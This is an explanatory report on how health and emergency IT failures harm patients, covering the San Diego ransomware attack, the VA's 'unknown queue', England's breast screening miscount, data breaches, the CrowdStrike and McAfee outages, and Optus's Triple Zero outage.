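This large drop is based on very few patients. The difference between 4 of 10 patients and 1 of 22 is statistically significant, but if one more patient had recovered well during the attack, it would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on an exact test. Patients during the attack may also have been harder to save. Across all the cardiac arrests in the study, 21% of patients during the attack had a heart rhythm that responds to a defibrillator, compared with 33% before and 47% after. The study also lacked complete data on how long each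 patient's heart had been stopped and whether a bystander had given CPR.

Pham and colleagues reasonably suggest that diversion may have delayed treatment, though they call the idea speculative because they lacked complete ambulance journey times. They cite research on marathons, which also disrupt ambulance traffic, that found longer journeys and more deaths within 30 days. Their own data suggest that crowding may also have contributed. The number of patients in intensive care rose by about a sixth, and among patients whose hearts stopped inside the two hospitals, 4 of 11 did well before the attack and 1 of 16 during it. That difference could easily be chance, but if it is real, longer ambulance journeys are unlikely to be the main reason.

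### Can both findings be right?

The national study found no extra deaths at neighbouring hospitals, while the San Diego study found far fewer good outcomes after cardiac arrest. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because cardiac arrests are a tiny part of a hospital's work. At the earlier survival rate of 40%, about nine of the 22 San Diego patients would have left hospital alive. Only four did, some with brain damage. Five extra deaths among the roughly 1,700 patients the two emergency departments admitted that month is about three per 1,000. Even if the attack caused all five, an effect of that size would fall within the national study's range for neighbouring hospitals.

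The national figures also average over very different attacks. The San Diego attack disrupted four hospitals at once for four weeks, while some of the 74 attacks caused little or no disruption. Duration probably matters too. Dameff and colleagues mention a study that found no change in mortality from WannaCry, a malicious program that infected more than 80 British hospitals in 2017, but that attack lasted less than a day.

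More studies of the existing kind may not settle the question. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms* collected 59 studies of cyberattacks on health care but could not combine their results, because some reported survival rates, some counted cancelled appointments and some gave first-hand accounts. Studies based on hospital admissions are also likely to miss the patients whom a longer journey is most likely to kill, those who die in the ambulance or soon after reaching the emergency department.

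A better study would start from ambulance records. Researchers would group patients by the hospital that would normally have received them, even if they were taken elsewhere, so that the result didn't depend on which patients a hospital turned away. They would count every death over the following months, including deaths before admission. With each patient's journey time, they could also separate the effect of a longer drive from the effect of a crowded emergency department. They would need records from many attacks, because these two hospitals received only 22 patients with out-of-hospital cardiac arrests even during a month-long outage that affected a quarter of a large county's hospital care.

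## Harm without an outage: lost orders, missed invitations and slower logins

When ransomware shuts down a hospital's computers, staff soon notice and switch to paper. A system can also harm patients while appearing to work normally, by losing a small share of the work it handles or slowing all of it slightly. Staff then see no reason to switch to backup procedures.

If a doctor orders a follow-up appointment and the order is lost before it reaches the scheduling clerk, the doctor still sees a completed order. The clerk's list is one name shorter, which looks the same as a slightly quieter day. Only the patient might notice, and many patients assume that the hospital will write when it is ready. Ordinary IT monitoring misses the loss because it checks whether servers respond and programs run, and they do. To catch it, someone has to compare the number of orders sent with the number received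 and investigate any difference. Few people would think to do that unless they already suspected that orders could go missing.

HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England's health service, is looking into losses of this kind. Its interim report from October, *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026), deals with patients who "disappear" from staff worklists in the national referral system. The report is part of a wider investigation, described in HSSIB's *Electronic patient record systems* (2026), into record systems that have contributed to harm from missed or delayed care.

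In July 2026, Potigny (2026) reported in *Thousands of hospital discharge letters may not have reached GPs* that about 7,300 discharge letters issued by Jersey's hospital since February may not have reached family doctors electronically. The fault was in software linking the hospital's computers to the doctors', and the doctors' representative body called it a risk to patient safety, according to Sharp (2026) in *Hospital discharge letter crisis a "risk to patient safety"*. A discharge letter typically lists new medicines and the tests a patient still needs, and a doctor who isn't expecting one won't notice that it hasn't arrived.

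In October 2026, GPs also complained formally that a £67 million computer system at Derriford Hospital in Plymouth was failing to handle health records (North, *Doctors' fury as computer glitch causes critical incident at Derriford hospital*). Their complaint is not evidence that anyone was injured.

### The unknown queue

The best-documented case is the VA's "unknown queue". On 24 October 2020, the VA hospital in Spokane switched to a new record system from Cerner, which Oracle later bought. To order an appointment, test or scan, a doctor picked a location from a drop-down list. The software matched each type of order to the places that could carry it out, but the list also offered locations with no match. If the doctor chose one of those, the system accepted the signature, showed the order as successfully placed, and sent it to a queue that hospital staff did not know about and could not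 open.

VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) notes that the VA's old record system would have shown an alert and blocked the signature. The new system removed this safeguard, probably unintentionally. One VA briefing compared the queue to a post office that hides undeliverable letters behind a bush.

Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported missing orders because patients had been asking about scans that nobody had scheduled. The next day Cerner found more than 2,000 lost orders from the changeover, when staff had to retype radiology orders from the old system. By June 2021 the system had lost 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 orders for other services.

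Even after the queue was found, a Cerner employee had to send the hospital a daily list of stuck orders, and staff had to cancel and re-enter each one. Cerner removed the unmatched locations from the drop-down list in September 2021, almost eleven months after the first report, and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. The VA could not produce its own list of stuck orders until March 2022.

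On 23 June 2022 the head of the VA's record programme told the inspectors that the work was complete and the queue held 28 orders on average. That morning the inspectors had found 522 across six hospitals. According to a VA letter, the average of 28 was for Spokane alone, so both figures may be right. If so, the VA had got the problem under control at the first hospital while orders were still accumulating elsewhere. In testimony to Congress, VA OIG (2024) said that VA leaders also knew in 2021 that users were struggling with the system and still chose to install it at four more medical centres.

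### How many patients the queue harmed

VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the orders and identified 149 adverse events. They graded two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. The VA defines minor harm as no injury, no extended hospital stay and no higher level of care, so almost two-thirds of the 149 events counted as harm were delays without a recognised injury. The inspectors did not independently check the VA's data.

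One of the two major cases involved a homeless veteran with depression who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist restarted the patient's antidepressants and ordered another appointment in four weeks, but the order went to the unknown queue and nobody booked it. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran called a crisis line from a park, with a plan to use a razor, and was admitted to a psychiatric ward. This patient's treatment depended on booking the appointment, a task most people would class as administration. US law exempts purely administrative software from its rules for medical devices.

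Some cases graded as minor harm may deserve a higher grade. One patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment to learn how to manage it. Shortly before that appointment, a doctor found that the diabetes was still uncontrolled and diagnosed kidney disease caused by it. Diabetic kidney disease usually takes years to develop, so the delay may have made little difference, but it is hard to be confident that the delay caused no injury.

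### What the VA and Cerner replied

VA Deputy Secretary Donald Remy accepted the inspectors' two recommendations but disputed much of their account. He said the queue was a failsafe that catches undeliverable orders for staff to correct, and he blamed unfilled orders mainly on human error. He said the radiology orders did not belong in the count, because they were for walk-in patients and clinicians had created them by mistake. He blamed the other 2,512 on "a shared failure of process, not technology", saying that for six weeks staff had neglected the backlog and Cerner had not reminded them to check it.

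According to a record Cerner produced, a VA official approved the queue in January 2020. The official and the official's supervisor told the inspectors they had not known of it before the launch, and VA managers could not find the email cited in the record. A Cerner executive said every customer has such a queue and monitors it. Customers had been describing problems with it on the company's user forum since 2014.

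Remy was right that holding a faulty order is better than deleting it. Managers at the VA's north-western hospitals wanted to keep the queue once they knew how to use it, and the inspectors agreed that it worked as designed. But such a failsafe protects patients only if someone watches it. Blaming human error is unconvincing when the software offered doctors the wrong choice and then confirmed it. Even if Remy's objection to the radiology orders is correct, it changes only the number of lost orders, not the injuries that the VA's own clinicians found.

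The VA's leaders were slow to acknowledge those injuries. In December 2021, VA staff sent the head of the record programme details of patients who had been harmed. In April 2022, she told Congress she did not believe there was any evidence that the system had harmed anyone.

### How 450,000 missed invitations became 5,000

In England, by contrast, officials announced far more harm than they could support. On 2 May 2018 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that about 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had missed their final routine breast screening since 2009. Cancer Research UK's *450,000 women missed out on breast screening appointments ‘due to computer error’* (2018) reported the explanation given at the time, a computer error.

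Hunt also said that between 135 and 270 women might have had their lives shortened. In the text of his statement, which the MP Richard Drax published, he warned that this estimate came from statistical modelling, not reviews of patients, and that the true number might be considerably lower. He added that some of the women would probably have been alive if the failure had not happened.

The error came from two ways of counting a woman's age. The screening programme's software went by year of birth, so a woman counted as 71 from 1 January of the year she would turn 71. The University of Oxford, which runs a trial called AgeX on widening the age range for screening, gives the example of a woman born in October 1944 and screened in May 2012. The programme invites women every three years, so she would next be due in May 2015. She would still be 70 then, but the software would count her as 71 and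 not invite her.

The programme had worked roughly like this since the late 1980s. Its letters told women not to expect an automatic invitation if they would be 70 or over in three years' time. In November 2013, officials wrote a specification that in effect called for screening every 36 months until a woman reached 71. Under that rule, the woman in the example was due an invitation. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) concluded that the specification rested on a misunderstanding of how the programme worked. Nobody changed the software to match the specification or told the screening units to work differently.

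Officials investigating in 2018 compared the invitations with the specification, which made years of normal operation look like a fault. They also applied the specification, written in 2013, to women who were due for screening from 2009.

The review found that about 5,000 women had missed an invitation, roughly 1% of the number announced. It blamed both mistakes by staff using two unwieldy computer systems and an algorithm that did not match how the units invited women. According to the Oxford team, the only relevant software error came in July 2016, when a new option let some 70-year-olds into the trial, in which half the participants got no further invitation. The team was defending its own trial, but the review also cleared the trial of blame.

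The review said that "there was no incident" if the 2013 specification had neither changed policy nor given women a legitimate expectation of another screening. It said that whether policy had changed was a matter of debate.

The estimate of shortened lives was even weaker because the original rate was doubtful. Applied to 5,000 women, that rate would give between one and three shortened lives. Cancer Research UK's *Breast screening error women need reassurance not misleading statistics* (2018) cites the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who pointed out that the benefit of screening is more disputed in older women. There was also no good evidence on what happens to a woman who misses her last screening after attending the earlier ones.

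The false alarm also caused harm. Worried women overwhelmed the helplines, and many stayed anxious until they got their catch-up screening results. Thousands had been "warned unnecessarily" (Postelnicu, *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening incident in England, review finds*). Screening can also lead to treatment that a woman doesn't need.

Records that break a rule count as failures only if the service was supposed to follow that rule. The VA's figures are more reliable here because clinicians reviewed individual orders to find out what had happened to each patient. The English review recommended managing the screening systems according to the clinical harm their failure would probably cause, which amounts to giving them a consequence rating. In its response to the *Independent Breast Screening Review*, the UK government accepted all the recommendations.

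### Slower logins after data breaches

A system can also cause harm by delivering information a little late. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) studied 3,025 US hospitals between 2012 and 2016, about 10% of which had had a data breach, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019). They looked at how long patients waited for an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity used to diagnose heart attacks, and at how many heart attack patients died within 30 days. They compared how these measures changed at hospitals after a breach with how they changed at other hospitals over the same period.

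In the three years after a breach, the wait for an electrocardiogram, which guidelines limit to ten minutes, grew by up to 2.7 minutes. The death rate rose by up to 0.36 percentage points, or 36 extra deaths per 10,000 heart attacks. The researchers, quoted in HIPAA Journal, noted that the death rate had been falling by about 0.4 points a year, so the increase would cancel roughly a year of progress. A single hospital would be very unlikely to notice the increase, because one that treated 200 heart attacks a year would have less than one extra death annually.

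The researchers attribute the rise in waits and deaths to hospitals tightening security after a breach. Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) lists extra authentication steps, longer passwords and quicker automatic log-outs, any of which could delay a nurse or doctor in an emergency. Johnson argued that the timing supports this explanation, because the rise continued for about three years, much as it would if hospitals were gradually introducing new measures.

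For deaths, the timing is weak evidence because *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (Choi and Johnson, 2019), an earlier version of the research, used a death rate averaged over 36 months. If a hospital's true death rate jumped by 0.36 points straight after a breach and stayed there, the average would be 0.12 points higher after one year, 0.24 after two and 0.36 after three, so a sudden change would look gradual. The averaging does not explain the longer waits for electrocardiograms.

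Most breaches in the earlier version involved loss, theft or unauthorised access rather than hacking. A stolen laptop is unlikely to disrupt an emergency department directly, which is a reason to suspect that the hospital's response caused the delays. But it is less obvious that a hospital would respond to a stolen laptop by making everyone's login slower. Johnson acknowledged that the researchers could not tell which security measures, if any, had caused the delays. Their method accounts for lasting differences between hospitals, such as size, but not for other changes around the time of a breach, such as new management or a new record system.

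A later study, *Impacts of Hospital Data Breach on Healthcare Quality* (Chen, Chou and Peng, 2025), found the opposite in about 1.3 million emergency admissions to 12 Florida hospitals from 2013 to 2017. After a breach, patients waited about half an hour less to be admitted, and the in-hospital death rate for heart attack patients fell by one percentage point. The researchers suggest that the breached hospitals had improved their IT. However, the study covered few hospitals, and the 95% range for the fall in the death rate, 0.06 to 2 percentage points, barely excludes zero.

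The two studies covered different hospitals and counted deaths differently, so both could be right if the effect of a breach depends on what a hospital changes afterwards. Slower logins are a plausible but not established cause of deaths, and the evidence is weaker than Neprash and colleagues' evidence on ransomware. Hospitals could test this more directly by introducing a new login rule in some departments before others, then comparing login times and waits for treatment. In the meantime, Johnson suggests a "break glass" override that would let staff reach a patient's information immediately in an emergency.

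## How one automatic update disabled hospital computers

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to the security product Falcon crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, including some in hospitals. The US company CrowdStrike sells Falcon to large organisations to detect and block attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the release time as 04:09 UTC and the withdrawal time as 05:27. Computers that came online after the withdrawal were safe, but millions of others had already installed the update automatically during those 78 minutes.

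### The missing value

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. The sensor's code changes only when CrowdStrike releases a new version. Between versions, the company sends out content files, which list patterns of behaviour for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike classes these files as configuration data, not code. The files let the company respond to a new kind of attack without waiting for customers to install new software.

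In February 2024, version 7.11 of CrowdStrike's sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. Content files for this feature had 21 fields, each holding a pattern to compare with a value from the computer. But the sensor's code supplied only 20 values, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

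For almost five months the mismatch did no harm, because every file had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the value. The file released on 19 July had a specific pattern there, so the sensor tried to fetch a value that did not exist.

The sensor kept a list of 20 memory addresses, each pointing to one of the values. To find the 21st value, it read the memory just past the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read. It treated what it found there as an address and tried to read from it, but the address was invalid. The sensor did not check that the list was long enough, and CrowdStrike added that check six days later.

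When an ordinary program fails in this way, Windows closes only that program. But this part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory and hardware that all other programs use. When kernel code fails in this way, Windows halts the whole computer because continuing could corrupt data. Security companies accept the risk of a crash because a program in the kernel can monitor everything on the computer and stop a malicious process before it acts, as CIO Dive explained in March 2026.

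CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file within an hour and a half, but restarting often didn't fix computers that had already received it. The file was saved on the disk, and Falcon loads early in startup to catch malware that also loads early, so many computers crashed again before they could download the corrected file. At first, someone had to repair each machine by hand. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2024 that the company later introduced automated repairs. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update.

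### Why the checks missed it

CrowdStrike did test the feature, but all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field, as the early files had, so they missed the error too. A separate program, the validator, checked each new content file against a written definition of the feature. The validator passed the file because the definition listed 21 values, but nobody had checked that the definition matched the code.

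CrowdStrike said it released the July patterns without further testing partly because the four sets of named-pipe patterns it had released in March and April had all worked. But none of those earlier sets had used the faulty field, so their success was no evidence that the field worked.

CrowdStrike tested each new version of the sensor by machine and by hand, installed it on its own computers, and gave it to early adopters before offering it to everyone else, but it sent content files to all customers at once. The company had in effect given the files a lower consequence rating because they were data, although kernel code read them and a bad file could crash a computer just as bad code could. Meyers told Congress that the company was now "treating the content updates as code", according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. Regulators can make a similar distinction by type. The EU's AI Act, for example,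 does not count components used solely for cybersecurity as safety components.

Delaying sensor updates did not protect customers either. CrowdStrike let them keep chosen computers one or two sensor versions behind the latest, so that others would discover any faults first. This setting applied only to the sensor's code, although a hospital could reasonably have believed that it protected its most important machines. The content file went to every online Windows computer running version 7.11 or later. That version was almost five months old, so even a customer two versions behind had probably installed it.

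### What hospitals lost

On the day of the outage, hospitals told the American Hospital Association that the effects ranged from almost nothing to delayed procedures, cancellations and diversions. Some hospitals were also affected because local emergency call centres were down, according to the association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024). Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, lost access to patient records and scheduling. It cancelled all non-urgent visits but kept emergency care open, according to TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments*.

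*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) is the best attempt to count the disruption. Tully, Rao and colleagues already ran a system that monitored US hospitals' internet connections for signs of ransomware. It checked which of a hospital's public internet addresses responded every three hours, and contacted the interfaces through which other software requests patient records every two and a half hours. The researchers compared the results for 19 July with those for the two weeks on either side.

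A study of data from 2,232 hospitals found disruptions at 759, or 34%. On 19 July, 128 record interfaces stopped responding, compared with about six on a typical day before the outage. The study does not describe any check that each affected network used Falcon, so some of the 759 hospitals may have had unrelated faults.

The researchers tried to work out what 1,098 disrupted services were for by visiting their web addresses and reading the code of their pages. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, staff portals for patient records, and fetal monitoring, which was also at issue in the Springhill case. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff rotas and networked printers, and 58 supported research. The largest group was 631 services that were either irrelevant to patients, such as donation pages and alumni sites, or impossible to identify.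 The patient-facing category is broad, since it covers websites with advice for expectant mothers as well as fetal monitoring.

The record interfaces of 52 health organisations, which ran 299 hospitals, went down for a median of 5.1 hours. That figure is approximate because the checks were two and a half hours apart, so an outage recorded as five hours could have lasted anywhere from two and a half to seven and a half. The figure is also for servers, which IT staff could repair in one place, and ward computers may have taken longer to repair. The address scans found 43 outages of more than two days.

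The count of 759 could be too high, but it could also be too low. Tully and colleagues included only organisations that used Epic, one of several brands of record system, and their scans could easily miss services behind firewalls or in commercial data centres. They did not measure patient outcomes. A hospital whose record interface failed may have had another way to reach the records, or may have treated hundreds of patients without them. By the grades of evidence used for the other cases, the disruption is well documented, but there is no documented injury.

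### The same failure in 2010

The CrowdStrike outage had a close precedent on 21 April 2010, when the antivirus company McAfee sent its corporate customers a new file of virus descriptions. The file caused McAfee's software to wrongly flag svchost.exe, a program Windows needs to run many background services, as a virus. The software blocked and quarantined the program on computers running one version of Windows XP, and the computers shut down, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*.

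About a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumas, a spokeswoman said in Deccan Herald's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk*. Police and fire departments in Lexington, Kentucky, also reported problems, according to Prince (2010), in *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*. McAfee said the file had affected only 0.5% of its corporate customers, according to eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. Both figures can be true, and the low overall share did not lessen the disruption for patients in Rhode Island.

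Repair was hard for much the same reason as in 2024. Large organisations distributed virus definitions through a central McAfee tool, which seems to have spread the bad file faster. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* noted at the time that the tool could not undo the damage because the affected computers had lost their network connections.

Representative Eric Swalwell told the 2024 hearing that Symantec, another security company, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates in increments, removed code from the kernel, and built a way for a computer to return automatically to a working state. CrowdStrike had used staged releases for its own sensor, but not for content files.

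### How a staged rollout limits the damage

In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a few machines first, then to more only if those machines continue to work properly. CrowdStrike calls each group of machines a ring. After releasing a file to one ring, it waits for data on crashes, slowdowns and false alarms, then either releases the file to the next ring or withdraws it.

Suppose the first ring had been 1% of computers, chosen at random, and CrowdStrike had waited two hours before updating the second. Of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have been in the first ring. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file, so the other 8.4 million would never have received it. In a hospital with 6,000 computers, about 60 would have crashed. If a technician needs 15 minutes per computer, repairing 60 would take 15 hours of work, which a small team could finish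 in a morning. Repairing all 6,000 would take 1,500 hours, or 30 hours without a break for a team of 50.

The example assumes that CrowdStrike would have noticed the problem just as quickly with 1% of the crashes, but it might not have if it had waited for customers to complain. A crashed computer can't report that it has crashed, so the monitoring has to stop the rollout when computers in a ring suddenly stop reporting.

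How a company picks the 1% also matters. If the first ring is 1% of customers, a faulty update disables all the computers at a few hospitals, but those hospitals can send patients to neighbours whose computers still work. If the ring is a random 1% of computers, the update disables only a small share of each hospital's computers, but one of the 60 disabled might be the server that everything else needs.

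A staged release cannot catch a fault that stays hidden during the trial. Sensor 7.11 already contained the mismatch when it went through a staged release in February, but early adopters saw nothing wrong because no file had yet used the 21st field.

Automatic rollback restores computers that fail during a staged rollout. Each computer keeps a copy of its last working state and restores it after failing to start several times in a row. This has to happen without a person's help and preferably without a network connection, since a computer that cannot start may have no one available to fix it and no connection. A hospital benefits from having both staging and rollback, because staging limits how many computers fail and rollback limits how long each is out of use.

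### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft have changed

CrowdStrike now releases content files in stages to successive groups of computers. Customers can choose to get them early or late, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes finer controls that let customers set separate schedules for test machines, ordinary workstations and critical systems, and keep a group of computers on a fixed content version. The sensor can also detect repeated crashes and automatically put the computer into a safe mode.

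With these controls, a hospital can update its back-office computers before those on its wards, in effect rating each computer by the consequences of its failure. This helps only if the hospital knows which systems the wards depend on. A bedside computer on the slowest update schedule is little use if the server that checks passwords was in the first group to update and has failed. Staggered updates also require some customers to go first. If every customer chose the latest date, the files would again reach everyone at once.

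In *Windows security*, Microsoft announced that partner companies must release all updates to security products gradually, to successive groups of computers, and monitor the results. Microsoft has also built Quick Machine Recovery, which lets a computer that cannot start download a repair from Windows Update. However, on the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows 11, which most hospitals use, the feature is off until an administrator turns it on. Hospitals whose administrators have not considered it therefore probably don't have it enabled.

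The most ambitious change is to move security software out of the kernel. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft released interfaces that let security products watch and block activity from outside it. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists eight products that will use them, with Falcon due in the first quarter of 2027. In it, CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu described the interfaces as a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel protection, not replace it. CrowdStrike argues that attackers work in the kernel too. Independent experts quoted by CIO Dive agreed that security software outside the kernel can be slower and easier for malware to disable.

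If the security software had run outside the kernel, the 2024 fault would probably have crashed only that program instead of the whole computer. That change alone would not have prevented the 2010 failure, because McAfee's software worked as designed when it blocked a file that matched a virus description, and any product that can block files can block one that Windows needs. Microsoft's new interfaces include a recovery mechanism for rules that cause trouble at startup, which would be more relevant to a repeat of McAfee's mistake.

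### The danger of updating too slowly

Delaying updates also puts patients at risk. WannaCry spread in 2017 through outdated Windows computers and led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments in the National Health Service, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. When an attack forces a hospital to work without its computers, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. The median for record interfaces in the CrowdStrike outage was five hours, so on hours of downtime alone, a hospital that delays its updates would have to avoid more than a hundred such outages to make up for one extra successful attack.

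The harm from an outage depends on more than its length. Ransomware usually hits one hospital group at a time, and neighbouring hospitals take its ambulances. A faulty update can hit those neighbours, the outside laboratories and the emergency call centre on the same morning, so each loses its usual fallback. Five hours of this kind of outage may do more harm than five hours of an ordinary one, although nobody has measured how much more.

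The case for installing software fixes quickly has become stronger this year. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalls that as Chicago's chief information officer he routinely held back fixes until other organisations had tried them. He argues that waiting is now too risky for anyone. In November 2026 the US National Security Agency told organisations to fix newly found flaws in PHP, the software behind most websites, or take their systems offline. Attackers were exploiting the flaws within days. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities that month.

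Goldstein is right about delays of weeks, but his argument is much weaker against delays of hours. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reported that after the company began staging its content updates, it was still releasing 10 to 12 a day. With a two-hour first ring, most computers would get each new set of patterns two hours late, and their existing protection would keep working in the meantime. Fixes for flaws that attackers are already using are more urgent, but even these can go to a few machines in the morning and the rest by the afternoon.

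Hurried changes also cause outages, as former security officials pointed out after a run of failures in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Goldstein notes that the organisations attributed those failures to routine work on live systems, not attacks. In one of them, Microsoft 365 broke down and left hospitals and others without email for more than 12 hours (Sellers, 2026, *Hospitals, airlines and governments hit by Microsoft outage*).

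The security agency's alternative of going offline is harder for a hospital than for most organisations. Disconnecting a website that only takes donations costs some money, but disconnecting one that gives patients their test results or lets doctors at another hospital see scans can harm patients if the outage lasts long enough. An administrator facing an urgent warning has little time to find out which kind of website it is.

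## How routine network changes blocked emergency calls

In 2025, Optus, Australia's second-largest mobile carrier, was upgrading the software on 18 firewalls. Its contractor Nokia worked on them one at a time, and the first 15 upgrades went well. The sixteenth, on 18 September, blocked about three-quarters of the calls from part of the network to Triple Zero (000), Australia's emergency number, for almost 14 hours. The callers were in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales.

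A firewall filters traffic between networks, and upgrading one is ordinary maintenance. The Optus board asked Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company, to find out how this upgrade blocked emergency calls. Her review, released in December 2025, found at least ten mistakes by Optus and Nokia. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, carries a detailed account of the review from the trade newsletter CommsDay. In *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, software engineer Lorin Hochstein lists the ten mistakes and disputes Schott's explanation of them.

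### The sixteenth firewall

Voice calls on the Optus network pass through session border gateways, which connect phones to the calling service. To isolate equipment safely, engineers first divert calls to another gateway, then lock the original so that it accepts no new calls. iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia* reports that Optus told a Senate inquiry Nokia's staff had applied the lock without diverting the calls, so calls kept going to the locked gateway and were not accepted.

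The lock wasn't necessary. Engineers can normally upgrade this kind of firewall without isolating anything, and they had not locked a gateway for any of the six previous upgrades of this kind. But an Optus engineer had doubts about the procedure and decided to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution". That would have been reasonable if someone had also diverted the traffic. In its request to Nokia's operations centre in Chennai, India, Optus asked for the lock but did not clearly ask for the diversion.

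Several people could have noticed that the diversion was missing. Some Optus network engineers missed the planning meetings in early September. On 17 September Nokia staff chose a written procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include the diversion, although they had used a newer one at the same exchange a few weeks earlier. Three colleagues reviewed and approved the choice. Nokia then told Optus that work would start that night and got no reply.

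The plan also scheduled the lock for one night and the upgrade for the next. Schott could not explain why. Doing both in a single session would have put the gateway out of use for about six hours, mostly while people were asleep. Under the two-night plan, it would stay locked throughout the following day.

Staff locked the gateway shortly after midnight. Ordinary calls failed briefly until phones registered with another gateway. Emergency calls kept failing because a phone tries to register again for each one. For most of that day, people in Adelaide could probably make ordinary calls but not call an ambulance.

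The first 15 upgrades could not have revealed the problem, because engineers carried out the sixteenth differently.

### What the ratings removed

Nokia recorded the change as "no impact" and "urgent". According to TelSoc, this assessment let the change bypass a deeper engineering review. Optus's equipment database separately listed the firewall as "low risk", so the plan never went to the Change Advisory Board, a senior group that examines dangerous changes. In either review, people who had not written the plan would have examined it, and one of them might have asked where emergency calls would go.

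"No impact" was probably a fair description of the six earlier upgrades, which left the gateway alone, but it was no longer true once the engineer added the lock. Nokia may have carried the label over from those jobs without checking whether the steps had changed. The "low risk" label may have been defensible for the firewall itself, but the calls failed at the gateway. A database that rates each device separately won't show this risk unless it also records which other devices engineers have to disable to work on that one.

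The "urgent" label is harder to understand, because Optus had begun preparing this upgrade on 5 August, more than six weeks ahead, and had plenty of time for a review. A change can be urgent and still have no effect on service, as with an overdue security fix that is simple to install, but Schott found the combination of labels unjustified in this case.

### Thirteen hours of warnings

The first alert appeared within minutes of the work starting, and Nokia's engineers assumed that the upgrade itself had set it off. After another alert about half an hour later, Optus opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the firewall work was responsible, but neither company investigated further. Engineers then ran the standard checks to confirm that the work had gone well, but nobody noticed that the data showed the rate of failed calls rising.

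Optus also monitored Triple Zero calls, but only as a national total. Suppose a carrier normally handles 400 emergency calls an hour across the country, 40 of them through one gateway. If 30 of those 40 fail, the national total drops to 370, which could easily happen in a quiet hour. But the regional total drops from 40 to 10, which would be hard to explain without a fault. These regional numbers are close to the real ones, since callers made about 43 attempts an hour during the outage and about 32 failed.

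Between 10:13 am and 2:11 pm, five customers told Optus that they couldn't reach Triple Zero. All five described the problem correctly, and one asked for advice on buying a new phone. The operators were following a script that asked about immediate danger, and they passed none of the reports on.

Optus did not test an emergency call until the South Australian ambulance service reported a problem at 1:31 pm. It declared a major incident 20 minutes later, told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 pm, and restored service within minutes. If Optus had reacted to the 10:13 am call as it did to the ambulance service, the outage would have ended at around 11 am, more than three hours sooner.

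### A safety fix that may have backfired

An Australian phone that cannot use its own network for an emergency call should switch to any other carrier within range, which engineers call "camping on". During the outage, 66 of 605 attempts reached the rival carriers Telstra and TPG this way. Another 84 connected by a different route through Optus, and the remaining 455 failed.

Schott's best explanation for the low number is a timer that sets how long a phone keeps trying to place an emergency call before it looks for another way. Optus had cut the timer from 600 seconds to 10 because the regulator was worried about one model, the Google Pixel 6A, which could not reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call if it ran Android 12. A shorter timer would let the phone retry sooner. Google advised owners to install Android 13, which fixed the fault, but Optus kept the shorter timer for its whole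 network.

Laboratory tests suggest that how soon a phone reaches a rival network depends on more than how soon it gives up on its own. When the network rejected an iPhone's call within ten seconds, the phone usually tried a second address and often got through. When the phone received no response for 10 to 12 seconds, it started searching for a 3G network, although Australia's carriers had shut theirs down. Some of these phones connected to another carrier after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did. Samsung phones behaved differently but often took as long. A caller in an emergency may well hang up before a minute has passed.

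Other Australian carriers use timers of 150 to 600 seconds, and Schott found no other significant technical difference between how their networks and Optus' handle emergency calls. The timer is therefore a plausible cause of the lost calls, but the other networks had not been through the same failure, and longer timers might have led to just as many lost calls. Schott described the failure to camp on as possibly an industry-wide problem and called for an urgent joint investigation. Optus has gone back to a 600-second timer.

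### Counting calls and deaths

Published figures for the outage differ. In the first days, Optus counted 631 people who had tried to call, of whom about 480 failed, according to iTnews' *Optus says traffic not diverted away from firewall before upgrade*. Optus later told the Senate that calls from 605 numbers had failed. In Schott's breakdown, 150 of 605 attempts succeeded, which matches the 75% failure rate in most accounts. Some of the calls may have come from public defibrillator cabinets, which dial automatically when someone opens them.

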